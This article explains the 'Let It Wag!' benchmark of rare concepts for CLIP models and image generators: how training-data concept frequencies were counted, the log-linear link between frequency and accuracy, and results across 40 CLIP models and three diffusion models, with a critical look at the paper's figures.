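# Vishaal Udandarao and "Let It Wag!", a test of image models on rare concepts

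## The study behind the benchmark and how the test set was built

"Let It Wag!" is a test set for AI models that connect pictures with words. It contains about 130,000 photographs of 290 things that rarely appear in the web data used to train such models, such as the Kentucky Warbler, the Airbus A310 and eggnog. Vishaal Udandarao, a doctoral student in machine learning, and seven co-authors released it in 2024. The name plays on "long tail", the usual term for the many items in a collection that each occur rarely. Researchers use the set to measure how accurate a model is on things that were rare in its training data.

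Udandarao works with Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen and with Samuel Albanie at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. He says his main interest is data curation, the choice of what material a model trains on. Udandarao (2026) says he began his doctorate in October 2022 and worked on data curation at Google DeepMind in 2024 and Apple in 2025. He shares first authorship of the study behind "Let It Wag!" with Ameya Prabhu. The other authors are Adhiraj Ghosh, Yash Sharma, Philip Torr, Adel Bibi, Albanie and Bethge. Six of the eight first reported the central finding, for one family of models, in a shorter workshop paper, *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). The full paper followed that December at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

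### CLIP and the quarrel over "zero-shot"

That family of models is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. A CLIP model has two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training uses a large number of captioned images from the web. It adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in a similar direction to its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. Other groups have since trained many models in much the same way, including Google's SigLIP, and "CLIP model" here means any model of this kind.

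Such a model can sort photographs into categories without further training. To identify birds, a user writes a short text for each candidate species, such as "a photo of a Kentucky Warbler", and picks the species whose text vector lies closest in direction to the vector of the photograph:

predicted class = the class *c* that maximizes cos( *f*(image), *g*(text for *c*) )

Here *f* is the image network, *g* is the text network, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is largest when they point the same way. Researchers call this procedure zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled photographs from the bird test.

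"Zero-shot" used to have a stricter meaning. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, traces the term to conference papers from 2008 and 2009, in which no class appeared in both training and testing. A system might learn from horses and tigers, for example, and then have to recognize a zebra from a description. Researchers could guarantee this separation because they had assembled the training set themselves and knew what was in it. Nobody has read through the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train a CLIP model. If the model correctly names a golden retriever, it may well have trained on thousands of captioned pictures of golden retrievers.

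Both usages are coherent, and a model can be zero-shot in the newer sense but not the older one. Udandarao and his coauthors dispute the inference people draw from a high score, that the model can generalize to new things. Accuracy on a test whose labels the model never trained on is not evidence of this if those things were in the training data all along. Finding out whether they were requires counting how often they appear in that data.

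### How the researchers counted

Udandarao and colleagues started from 27 existing tests: 17 for classification, two for retrieval (matching captions to pictures from a large pool) and eight for image generation. From these they collected 4,029 concepts, meaning the things, activities and scenes that the tests cover. They then estimated how often each concept occurs in five public training sets: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. The numbers in the first four names give each set's approximate size in millions of image-caption pairs. LAION-Aesthetics is used to train image generators.

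The team first searched the captions for each concept, using an index that maps each word to the captions containing it. The search finds only exact matches, so a caption that reads "our Scottie at the beach" does not count toward the total for Scottish Terrier.

For the images they used RAM++, a model that takes a picture and a list of possible tags and gives each tag a confidence score. GPT-4 supplied a short description of every concept to help the tagger; a churro, for example, is a long, thin, ridged pastry, often dusted with sugar. The team counted a concept as present when its score reached 0.7. They had also considered CLIP itself and an object detector called OWL-v2 for this job, but both did poorly on fine distinctions between similar species or models. (Counting with CLIP would also have meant using the kind of model under study to measure its own training data.)

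The threshold strongly affects the tags. At 0.5, the tags for one street scene included "blanket" and "water". At 0.7, only ten tags remained, most of them clearly apt, such as "bus", "traffic" and "pedestrian". The authors also point out that the link between frequency and accuracy was strongest at 0.7, which is a slightly questionable reason to choose a setting in a study of that link. The choice does little harm, though, because counts from the captions alone, which don't involve RAM++, show the same trend.

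Finally, the researchers intersected the two searches, counting a pair toward a concept only if the concept was in both the caption and the image. This count is the concept's frequency. They required both because web captions often have little to do with their pictures. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, 36.5% of pairs had no concept in common between image and caption, compared with 5.3% in LAION-400M. The researchers checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand and found 40.5% and 7%, close enough to trust the automatic figures. For LAION-400M alone, tagging the images took 2,070 hours on a single GPU machine, and indexing the captions took 7,200 hours on a single CPU machine.

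A pair counts only if both searches find the concept, so a miss in either search removes the pair from the count. The estimated concept frequencies are therefore probably too low, which matters for a test built from the concepts with the lowest counts.

### The log-linear trend

With the counts in hand, the team compared each concept's frequency with the accuracy of CLIP models on it. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the frequency grew by a constant factor. In symbols:

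accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(concept frequency)

where *b* is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in examples buys. The figures below are the average accuracies, in percent, of two of the models. ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 are the names of their image networks, the second being the larger.

| Training pairs containing the concept | ViT-B-16 trained on CC-12M | ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M |
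|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 25.6 | 58.9 |
| 10–100 | 32.1 | 62.4 |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1 | 76.7 |

The CC-12M model gains 6.5 points of accuracy in the first tenfold step, 13.6 in the second and 11.4 in the third, or about ten and a half on average. If its training data held 1,000 pairs for some bird, another ten points would take roughly 10,000 pairs, and ten more would take 100,000. The "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this pattern, in which steady gains in accuracy require multiplying amounts of data. The LAION-400M model starts much higher and gains only about six points per tenfold step, so the amount of data needed for ten more points varies from model to model. Udandarao and colleagues left open how it changes with model size.

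The trend holds for averages. The researchers grouped concepts of similar frequency and plotted the mean of each group, so single concepts can vary widely even though the correlation between group means is nearly perfect. The scatter is widest among the most frequent concepts. Some of these, such as "watch", "bear" and "park", have several meanings, and a broad concept like "dog" covers pictures that look very different. The researchers suggest that these ambiguities cause the dip in accuracy for the most common concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M.

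Models might also score well on frequent concepts merely because many training images of a concept are likely to include near-copies of the test images. To check, the team tested a CLIP model trained on a 200-million-pair set with the 50 million images most similar to test images removed. Overall accuracy fell, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. These checks make it hard to attribute the result to overlap or to one particular crawl of the web. Neither check varies the number of examples of a single concept while holding everything else fixed, which would require training experiments.

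### From rare concepts to a test set

Over two-thirds of the 4,029 concepts occur at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. More surprisingly, concepts that are rare in one dataset tend to be rare in the others. The correlation between the concept frequencies of two datasets ranges from 0.63, for CC-3M and LAION-400M, to 0.97, for CC-12M and YFCC-15M, even though the datasets differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred and their makers filtered them in different ways. Udandarao and his co-authors attribute this to the datasets all being samples of the same web, which has a long tail of rare concepts.

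This finding gave them the idea for the benchmark. If a concept that is rare in one crawl tends to be rare in the next, one list of rare concepts can be used to test any model trained on web data, including models whose developers keep the data private. The agreement is good but far from complete, and unfortunately the three lowest correlations (0.63, 0.74 and 0.76) all involve LAION-400M, the source of the list.

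Udandarao and his colleagues very probably chose the 290 concepts based on their frequency in LAION-400M alone. The main text of the paper describes them as the least frequent across all the training datasets, but the appendix, which is more detailed, and the conference slides name only LAION-400M.

The team searched Flickr, Bing and DuckDuckGo for photographs of each concept, using a method that Prabhu and others had developed for building classifiers from class names alone. They accepted only images dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with existing models' training data. They acknowledge that this reduces the overlap but does not eliminate it. An old photograph reposted in 2023 could pass the filter, and a model trained on a later crawl could have seen the test images themselves during training.

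Cleaning took several passes:

- An older image-recognition network, InceptionNet, turned every picture into a vector. The team compared all the vectors with one another and discarded the images in the lowest 5% of similarity, most of which would be search results that had nothing to do with the query. Some unusual but correct views of a concept may have gone with them.
- The same vectors served to find duplicates. Two images counted as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.9, or 0.95 for narrow categories, where two different photographs of the same aircraft type can look almost identical.
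- The researchers then went through the remaining images by hand and verified the labels.
- A second search for duplicates used perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short string of bits that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Within each class, the team removed images whose strings were within a threshold of 10 bits of each other.
- Finally they evened out the classes, which leaves about 450 photographs per concept.

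Manual checking is the most important step here because search engines are least reliable for things that few people photograph and label. If the images in a test of rare birds were mislabeled, correct answers would be marked wrong.

### What is on the list

The authors' examples include birds (Western Scrub Jay, Cassin's Finch, Prairie Warbler, Veery) and other animals (flatworm, newt, vine snake, Tibetan Mastiff). They also include aircraft such as the A310, the MD-11 and the Falcon 900, and plants and fungi such as the Mexican aster, the thorn apple and gyromitra, a genus of mushrooms. Household and other objects include the ladle, the letter opener, the dust jacket and the guillotine. Other examples are consommé, eggnog, a "stratified" texture and a few activities, such as cricket bowling.

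Every candidate concept for "Let It Wag!" came from an earlier test. Researchers had already built tests of bird species, flower species, pet breeds and aircraft variants, and "Let It Wag!" combines the rarest entries from those tests, which is why its list of concepts looks so specialized.

Some concepts on the list are common in ordinary life. None has a reported count above 9,489, which seems low for Scottish Terriers among 400 million captioned web images. The counting rule probably explains this, since an image counts only if its caption uses the exact name and the tagger is confident that the concept is present. "Rare" on this list therefore means rarely named and recognized together, and a few of the household objects and dog breeds may be pictured fairly often.

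The counts that the authors report for their own list are not quite consistent, either. They write that they removed every concept with a count of zero, so that each remaining one appeared at least once in LAION-400M. Yet among the least frequent concepts on the final list they name the Red-necked Grebe, the SR-20 aircraft and the globe-flower, each with a count of 0. It is also odd that the partridge and the Bank Swallow, at the top of the list, have the same count of 9,489.

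There is a larger discrepancy in the middle of the distribution. The paper gives a median count of 97.5 but also puts about half of the concepts, "approx. 140", below 1,000. With 290 concepts, a median of 97.5 means that at least 145 have counts of 97 or less. Even if almost no concepts had counts between 100 and 1,000, 140 would be slightly too low. Perhaps 1,000 is a mistake for 100, since about half of the concepts falling below 100 would fit the median. This is a guess, but the mean of 1,096 is compatible with it if the more common half of the concepts average a little over 2,000 pairs each.

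The concepts are still rare. Even the highest count on the list is only about one pair in 42,000, and the reported median is one in four million. But anyone who wants to relate accuracy to frequency within the 290 concepts should recompute the numbers first. The data for this is public in *frequency determines performance*, a companion release from Bethge's research group, Bethgelab. It contains the estimated frequencies from the caption search, the image search and their intersection. It also identifies the training pairs tagged with each concept in LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics.

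The photographs are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, as Bethgelab's *Let-It-Wag* (2024), under the permissive MIT licence. Udandarao made the first upload on March 11, 2024. The dataset's 131,000 rows are in a single portion labelled "train", although the whole set is for testing. A developer who collects everything on the site with that label would put the test set into the training data.

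### Rarely seen and never seen

The authors meant to exclude concepts with a count of zero from "Let It Wag!", because zero is the least trustworthy count their method produces. A concept may get a zero because it is absent from the training data, or only because one of the two searches missed it every time. They therefore did not intend the benchmark to be a zero-shot test in the old sense, made of absent concepts, though the paper's title might suggest one.

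For the CC-12M model in the table above, average accuracy was 16.5% on zero-count concepts and 25.6% on concepts with one to ten pairs, as one would expect if most of the zero-count concepts were truly absent from the training data. For the larger LAION-400M model, accuracy was 60.4% on zero-count concepts, slightly above the 58.9% on concepts with one to ten pairs. Either that model can correctly name concepts it never trained on about 60% of the time, or the count missed many concepts that were in the data. The second explanation seems more plausible in a collection of 400 million pairs, though the zero counts alone can't confirm it.

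Whether a concept is rare or absent also depends on the training data of the model being tested. A concept at the list's median has about 100 pairs in LAION-400M. CC-3M is about 120 times smaller, so at the same frequency it would be expected to have fewer than one. A model trained on CC-3M may therefore score low because its training data had no examples of many of the 290 concepts, while the same score from a model trained on LAION-400M would mean that dozens of examples were not enough. The benchmark is best suited to testing how well models trained on large crawls learn from few examples.

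The study treats each of the 290 concepts in isolation, so it doesn't cover pictures that combine two familiar things that never occurred together in training. A 2025 follow-up from the same lab, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test images with such combinations and found that training frequency again accurately predicted CLIP's performance. If CLIP models could reliably recognize a new thing as a combination of known parts, a rare concept made of common ones would need few training examples of its own.

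## How 40 CLIP models scored, and what the drop can show

In 2024 Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 existing CLIP models on "Let It Wag!" and compared each model's score with its accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard test, which has 1,000 classes such as goldfish and laptops. The models had between 102 million and 2.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Together they covered 13 training datasets, including private collections at OpenAI and Google.

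The models got no further training for either test. The researchers put each class name into 80 sentence templates that OpenAI had written for ImageNet, such as "a bad photo of a …" and "a drawing of a …". Each model's text network turned the 80 sentences into vectors, and their average represented the class, which made the result depend less on any one wording. The model then assigned each photograph to the class whose average was closest to the photograph's own vector. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time on "Let It Wag!" and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

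### The size of the drop

All 40 models did worse on the rare concepts. The table gives the accuracies of eight of them, in percent. The last column, the ImageNet gap, is a model's accuracy on ImageNet minus its accuracy on "Let It Wag!", in percentage points and calculated before rounding.

| Image network | Training data | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | CC-3M | 17.1 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
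| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool | 57.8 | 21.0 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI's private set | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-400M | 72.7 | 46.6 | 26.2 |
| ViT-L-14 | CommonPool | 76.4 | 47.0 | 29.4 |
| ViT-L-14 | DataComp | 79.2 | 63.0 | 16.2 |
| SO400M | WebLI (Google) | 83.4 | 67.3 | 16.1 |
| ViT-H-14 | DataComp-DFN | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

The paper's main text describes the drop as "upto 20%", which is too low. In the full results, the drop ranges from 11.5 to 36.8 points, averages about 23, and exceeds 20 for 26 of the 40 models.

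A small gap doesn't always mean a model does well on rare concepts. The CC-3M model in the first row loses only 14 points because it scores 17% on ImageNet to begin with, and it scores 3% on the rare concepts. The DataComp-DFN model in the last row has a gap of similar size, but its accuracy on the rare concepts is 86% of its ImageNet accuracy.

### What the slope of 1.58 describes

Udandarao and colleagues also plotted the two accuracies against each other and fitted a straight line to what they call the "higher capacity models". The slope is 1.58, so on that line a model that scores one point higher on ImageNet scores about 1.6 points higher on "Let It Wag!", and the gap shrinks by roughly 0.6 points. They take this as a sign that such models are closing the gap.

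"Higher capacity" here seems to mean accurate rather than large. A least-squares line through the 31 models that score above 50% on ImageNet has a slope that rounds to 1.58, and those 31 include one of the smallest networks in the study. A line through only the 14 models with more than 400 million parameters has a slope of about 2.4.

Neither line can be used to predict how a bigger model would score, because the models differ in training data as well as size. We should also expect the gap to narrow somewhat whenever an easier test is compared with a harder one, since a model at 80% on the easier test has little left to gain there. Even so, extending the 1.58 line to a perfect ImageNet score would give only about 92% on the rare concepts.

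Comparing models trained on the same data shows the effect of size more clearly. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, the gap was 24.8 points for the smallest network and 16.6 for a network 17 times its size. Among OpenAI's five models, the gap was 27.9 points for the smallest and 30.2 for the largest, even though ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 16 points. Making a model larger evidently narrows the gap with some training data but not with others.

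### The same network on different data

Seven of the 40 models use the ViT-L-14 image network. Their scores span 6.5 points on ImageNet and almost 18 on "Let It Wag!"

The most informative comparison is between CommonPool, a huge pool of captioned web images, and DataComp, a training set that the same project's researchers selected from it. Their ViT-L-14 models differ by 3 points on ImageNet and by 16 on the rare concepts, a gap that someone comparing only ImageNet scores would mostly miss. DataComp also beats the larger MetaCLIP training set by 5.6 points on the rare concepts, though their ImageNet scores are nearly identical (79.21% and 79.17%).

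So the choice of training data matters a lot for rare concepts, and ImageNet scores may not show the difference. It is less clear why DataComp does better. Its selection may have kept more examples of the 290 concepts, or removed pairs whose captions didn't match their pictures, so that the model learned more from each remaining example. Udandarao and his co-authors did not count concepts in DataComp, CommonPool or the MetaCLIP sets. For models trained on these sets, they rely on their finding that concepts rare in one web crawl tend to be rare in others. Researchers have since changed the mix of concepts directly during training, as in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2025).

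### How much of the drop is due to rarity?

The authors attribute the drop to the rarity of the concepts. Their own figures suggest that rarity is only part of the explanation.

The ViT-L-14 model trained on LAION-400M scored 72.7% on ImageNet and 46.6% on "Let It Wag!". On the 17 existing classification tests the study began with, it averaged 58.9% on concepts with one to ten training pairs and 62.4% on those with ten to 100. The reported median for "Let It Wag!" is about 100 pairs, so if only rarity mattered, the model should have scored in the 60s. Instead, it scored 12 points below even the average for the rarest group. By this rough estimate, rarity accounts for at most about half of the 26-point gap between ImageNet and "Let It Wag!".

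The other models fit the same pattern. Udandarao and colleagues report accuracy by concept frequency for ten models, and all ten did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on concepts with a count of zero in their own training data. Rare concepts should not be harder than absent ones, so something besides rarity must make "Let It Wag!" hard.

A good part of the drop probably comes from combining the rarest birds and aircraft from several tests into one list, which gives a model more similar-looking wrong answers to choose from. "Let It Wag!" includes the Prairie Warbler, the Kentucky Warbler and many other small birds, whereas most of ImageNet's classes look nothing like a Prairie Warbler. This may make "Let It Wag!" harder than ImageNet even though it has 290 classes instead of 1,000. Some of the older tests had only ten classes, which would have made a rare concept easier to pick out.

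CLIP models can sometimes tell similar-looking classes apart, though. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a newer model, HQ-CLIP, scores 85.3% on a test of car models and 11.3% on a test of aircraft variants. The gap could still be a frequency effect, if people on the web name the exact model of a car more often than the exact variant of an aircraft. Aircraft variants may also look more alike than car models do.

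Let It Wag! also uses different photographs from ImageNet, and new photographs alone can lower a model's score. ImageNetV2 is a second collection of photographs for ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. HQ-CLIP scores 7.5 points lower on it than on ImageNet, and a version of *SigLIP 2* (2025), a newer model from Google, falls from 83.5% to 77.8%. That drop of almost 6 points is about half of the 11.5-point gap of the best model in the 2024 comparison, but new photographs can't account for gaps of 25 or 30 points. Udandarao and his co-authors also say they chose their image sources partly to retain photographs that are very easy to classify.

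Researchers could measure this effect directly, because several items on the list, such as the ladle, guillotine, letter opener and eggnog, are also ImageNet classes. If a model recognized ladles much better in ImageNet's photographs than in the new ones, rarity could not be the reason. The paper does not include this comparison.

Class names are another possible cause. A CLIP model has to match the photograph to a text, which is hard if the text is "a photo of a DHC-8-300" and the model's training captions used "Dash 8" or just "plane". OpenAI tuned its 80 templates on ImageNet, and for specialized tests it used templates that name the category, such as "a type of bird". "Let It Wag!" uses the ImageNet templates for every concept, so some models may be better at recognizing these concepts than their scores suggest.

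Results for LaCLIP, another model Liang and colleagues list, fit the idea that text matters. Its developers used LAION-400M but had a language model rewrite the captions in varied wording. With a ViT-B-16 network, LaCLIP scores 69.4% on ImageNet and 48.4% on "Let It Wag!", while the ordinary model trained on LAION-400M scores 67.1% and 39.1%. Rewriting the captions added no photographs, but accuracy rose by about 9 points on the rare concepts and about 2 on ImageNet.

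Finally, developers may have selected their training data to do well on ImageNet, which would inflate their models' ImageNet scores. This can't be the main cause of the gap, because DataComp's selection favoured images resembling those in ImageNet, and DataComp models have some of the smaller gaps in the table. That selection may even have helped with rare concepts that are also ImageNet classes.

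Nobody seems to have published a critique of the benchmark, and the authors have not answered most of these objections in print. Their replies are mostly about the counting.

### Concepts with a count of zero

Three models trained on LAION-400M often classified zero-count concepts correctly, though they should have failed if a model needs examples of a concept. ViT-L-14 got 60.4% on these concepts, and two smaller networks got 47.4% and 51.8%. Each model's accuracy was within two points of its accuracy on concepts with one to ten pairs.

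Udandarao and colleagues left zero-count concepts out of their main plots because a count of zero is unreliable. The overall trend remained when they included these concepts. They also report that accuracy is significantly lower on zero-count concepts than on the rest. This is true of the seven models trained on smaller datasets, which score 3 to 9 points lower on them than on concepts with one to ten pairs. For the LAION-400M models, it is true only in comparison with concepts that have more than ten pairs.

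Missed examples probably explain most of this, since the researchers set their image tagger to avoid false matches even if it missed real ones. An accuracy of about 60% is what the frequency trend predicts for a concept with a few dozen image-text pairs.

Some of the accuracy on zero-count concepts may be real generalization. A name like "Red-necked Grebe" describes the bird, so a model that has learned to recognize other grebes has a fair chance of choosing correctly without having seen this one. The models trained on CC-3M, where a zero is most likely to mean real absence, got 4% to 5% on zero-count concepts. That is weak evidence about larger models, which have learned far more related concepts. The separate counts from the caption search would help show which zeros mean real absence. If a concept's name appeared in thousands of LAION-400M captions, for example, its zero would be poor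 evidence that the concept was absent.

### Evidence from inside ImageNet

Differences between tests matter less when comparing classes within a single test. Parashar, Li and colleagues did this at about the same time in *The Neglected Tails in Vision Language Models* (2024). They report that CLIP scores 60% to 80% on ImageNet overall but less than 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake. All the classes use the same templates and 1,000 options, and their photographs come from the same collection.

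Parashar and colleagues measured frequency differently, by asking large language models for synonyms of each class name and counting the training captions that contained any of them. This finds examples that an exact search for one name would miss, but it doesn't show whether the pictures contain the thing named. They also found a long tail in LAION, which they say is "presumably" the reason for the low scores. Their caution is reasonable because the night snake, for example, is rare in captions but also easy to confuse with the many other snakes in ImageNet.

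Udandarao and colleagues point out that Parashar's group counted concepts only in the captions of LAION-2B, then applied those counts to models trained on other data. They think this works because concept frequencies are so similar across web datasets. The two groups used different counting methods and both found that models tend to do worse on rare concepts, so this pattern is unlikely to come from one group's tagger or search.

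For an individual class, however, frequency predicts accuracy only loosely. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) compared CLIP models with classifiers trained conventionally on labelled images. CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on how common the class was, and the dependence weakened as the training data grew. This is compatible with the log-linear trend, which describes averages over groups of concepts, but it suggests that results from small datasets exaggerate how much frequency matters for a model trained on billions of pairs.

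Qu and Xie found in *Worse Together* that CLIP also did better on images combining two concepts when the pair had appeared together more often in the training data, after correcting for how common each concept was by itself. A photograph of a rare thing in unusual surroundings may therefore be difficult both because the thing is rare and because the training data seldom shows it in those surroundings.

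### Newer models

CLIP models released since the 2024 comparison have not all improved on rare concepts. Liang and colleagues report that HQ-CLIP, which was trained on machine-generated captions, scores 70.6% on ImageNet and 38.2% on "Let It Wag!". It beats OpenAI's original model with the same ViT-B-16 network by more than two points on ImageNet but scores about the same on the rare concepts. LaCLIP scores slightly lower than HQ-CLIP on ImageNet but 10 points higher on "Let It Wag!". One possible reason is that a machine-written caption may have "a small yellow bird" where a birdwatcher had written "Kentucky Warbler", while LaCLIP's rewriting started from the original text. Neither model matches the 56.6% that the best ViT-B-16 model reached in the 2024 comparison.

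There appears to be no published "Let It Wag!" score for SigLIP 2 or for any multimodal chat model, meaning a model that answers written questions about pictures. Most people now use chat models, but other tests do not settle how they would do on "Let It Wag!". *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) reports that the chat model Qwen2-VL matched SigLIP on conventional classification tests, with an average accuracy of 92.7%. But the chat models answered multiple-choice questions, and picking from a short list is much easier than picking from 290 similar names. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, notes that studies comparing chat models with CLIP reach conflicting conclusions depending on how they set the task.

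A good result from a chat model would also be harder to interpret than one from a CLIP model in 2024, because the photographs have been public since then and a recent model may have trained on them.

### Communities that are rare on the web

Based on their results, Udandarao and colleagues expect current models to do predictably worse for communities and societies that are underrepresented online, because web datasets all have similar long tails. They call for training methods that work better on rare material.

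The benchmark does not test this conclusion, which is an extrapolation from rare things to the belongings and surroundings of people who seldom appear on the web. Its list is mostly birds, other animals, aircraft, plants and objects, and it does not record whose lives the photographs come from. The conclusion is plausible but needs separate evidence.

Some of that evidence predates the benchmark. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) tested 25 CLIP models on images from blind and low-vision people. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower than on ordinary web images, with gaps ranging from 6.7 points for the best model to 22.8 for the worst.

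Blur and poor framing could explain much of that difference. But the researchers also compared objects within one collection of such images, recorded by blind and low-vision people of their own belongings. When the object was shown alone, the models correctly identified 58.9% of ordinary objects and 41.8% of objects related to disability. In cluttered scenes, they identified 50.9% and 25.8%. People from the same group recorded both types of object, so camera work is unlikely to explain differences of 17 and 25 points, though some of the disability objects may be harder to recognize for reasons other than rarity.

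## How text-to-image generators handled the rare concepts

A CLIP model identifies a rare bird from a photograph and can reach the right name partly by elimination, but a text-to-image generator has to produce the bird's appearance from a written prompt alone. In 2024 Udandarao and colleagues tested three generators on the "Let It Wag!" concepts: Stable Diffusion v2, the later Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a related model tuned for photorealistic images.

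All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. The researchers ran 50 steps per picture and left the other settings at their defaults.

### Prompts and failures

Two chat models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote four prompts for each concept. Their instructions were to describe a scene in at most 40 words, with a subject and a concrete action, in the style of the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They also had to treat every subject as a noun, which is awkward because some of the concepts are activities.

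The researchers marked the pictures they published as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The failures are of several kinds:

- Prompts for the chuck-will's-widow, a brown nocturnal bird, produced the wrong thing. The name imitates the bird's call, so it is no help to a model that doesn't already know what the bird looks like.
- For the ocarina, a small wind instrument, the authors judged that a model had not understood the concept at all.
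- Pictures of cricket bowling and pizza tossing misrepresented the activity.
- Aircraft pictures often showed the wrong model, and most did not show the whole plane.

Some of these failures may have little to do with rarity. Image generators of that period often drew moving bodies badly, so they might have drawn a common sport badly too. A plane could have been cropped because the prompt set a scene around it. Publishing pictures of common activities and planes, generated from similar prompts, would have helped to separate these causes. The paper also doesn't report how many pictures were correct, so the examples show how the generators failed but not how often.

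### Searching real photographs with generated pictures

For a number, Udandarao and colleagues turned to image search. If a generator draws a convincing Red-necked Grebe, the real photographs most similar to its picture should be of Red-necked Grebes. The test had four steps:

1. The researchers took the 25 rarest concepts in "Let It Wag!" and 25 frequent ones for comparison. Each generator drew four pictures of each concept.
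2. They assembled a pool of real photographs, with 100 chosen at random for each concept.
3. DINOv2, an image network that learns from pictures without captions, turned every generated picture and every photograph into a vector.
4. For each generated picture, they found the *k* photographs with the most similar vectors and checked whether those photographs showed the intended concept.

The score is the top-*k* match rate, which the paper calls CMC@*k*:

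match rate at *k* = share of generated pictures with at least one correct photograph among the *k* most similar

At *k* = 1, only the most similar photograph counts. The table gives the match rate for frequent concepts minus the match rate for rare ones, in percentage points.

| Generator | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
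| Stable Diffusion XL | 13.0 | 16.0 | 16.8 |

Every generator did worse on the rare concepts than on frequent ones, but it is hard to judge how much worse because the paper reports only the differences between the two. A drop from 90% to 77% and a drop from 20% to 7% would both appear as 13 points. Stable Diffusion XL has the largest gap, but we can't tell whether it is worse than the other generators on rare concepts or better on frequent ones.

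The samples are also small. Each group has 100 pictures, four for each of 25 concepts, and with match rates near 50%, chance alone could fairly easily produce a ten-point difference between two groups. All three generators show a gap in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence, but they drew the same concepts, so the three results are not independent.

The *k* = 5 figures in the last column are also odd. Each group has 100 pictures, so the match rates and the differences between them should be whole percentages. These three figures are not whole numbers, but all are multiples of 0.2, which would result from averaging the share of correct photographs among the five. The column may therefore show a slightly different measure from the one named in the paper.

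A more serious uncertainty is where the 25 frequent concepts came from. The paper describes them only as the "most frequent", but it also says the real photographs came from "Let It Wag!". If so, the frequent concepts must also be on the list of 290, and the test compared very rare things with somewhat less rare ones, such as the partridge and the eel. The gap for common things could then be much larger. If the frequent concepts came from the full 4,029 instead, they may be mostly things like chairs and cups, which are easier to tell apart than warblers regardless of how frequent they are.

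DINOv2 may also confuse similar species, so a perfect picture of a rare warbler could match photographs of a different warbler and count as a failure. The paper doesn't report repeating the search with real photographs in place of the generated ones, which would test for this. Later work suggests that DINOv2 does confuse species. In *TaxaAdapter*, Khurana, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues (2026) trained a species classifier on DINOv2 vectors from about 500,000 labelled photographs, and it still misidentified 28% of the real photographs held back for testing. The 2024 test used DINOv2's smallest network, with no training on species.

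### Attractive pictures and accurate faces

The search test is separate from the study's main evidence on generators, which covers 24 older models, not including Stable Diffusion XL, and ordinary prompts from eight existing tests. The main plots again show a log-linear trend, with aesthetic scores rising as a concept appears more often in LAION-Aesthetics.

An aesthetic score is a model's prediction of how attractive people will find a picture, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. *TreeAdapter* (Sun, Duan and Chen, 2026) compared an untuned generator, FLUX.2-klein, with five versions and rival systems trained on species photographs. The untuned model had the best aesthetic score on all three datasets, but its pictures of fish and insects matched the named species worst of the six.

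Udandarao and colleagues also measured how well each picture matched its prompt, but the automatic measure relies on a CLIP model, which itself has trouble with rare concepts. Human ratings avoid this problem, but existing ratings for these generators showed inconsistent trends, so the team ran its own small study on public figures.

The researchers took the names of 50,000 people from Wikidata, a public database, and searched for them in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics. About 10,000 appeared. They sampled 360 of these people for whom they had a reference photograph, adjusting the sampling for frequency. Stable Diffusion v1.4 then generated a "headshot of" each person.

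Six volunteers compared the generated pictures with the reference photographs. Each rated 72 pictures, and a tenth of the pictures went to three raters to check consistency. They scored each picture as accurate (1 point), somewhat accurate (0.5) or not accurate (0). The average score rose with the logarithm of the number of captions containing the person's name.

The test on people is better evidence of what generators learn from few examples than the bird and aircraft pictures are. A person's name gives almost no information about their face, so a generator can't infer the face from the parts of the name, as it might infer a bird's appearance from "Red-necked Grebe". People are also good at comparing faces. The test has two weaknesses. The half mark could go to a picture of the right sort of person with the wrong face, and examples were counted from captions alone, without checking that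 the person was in the image.

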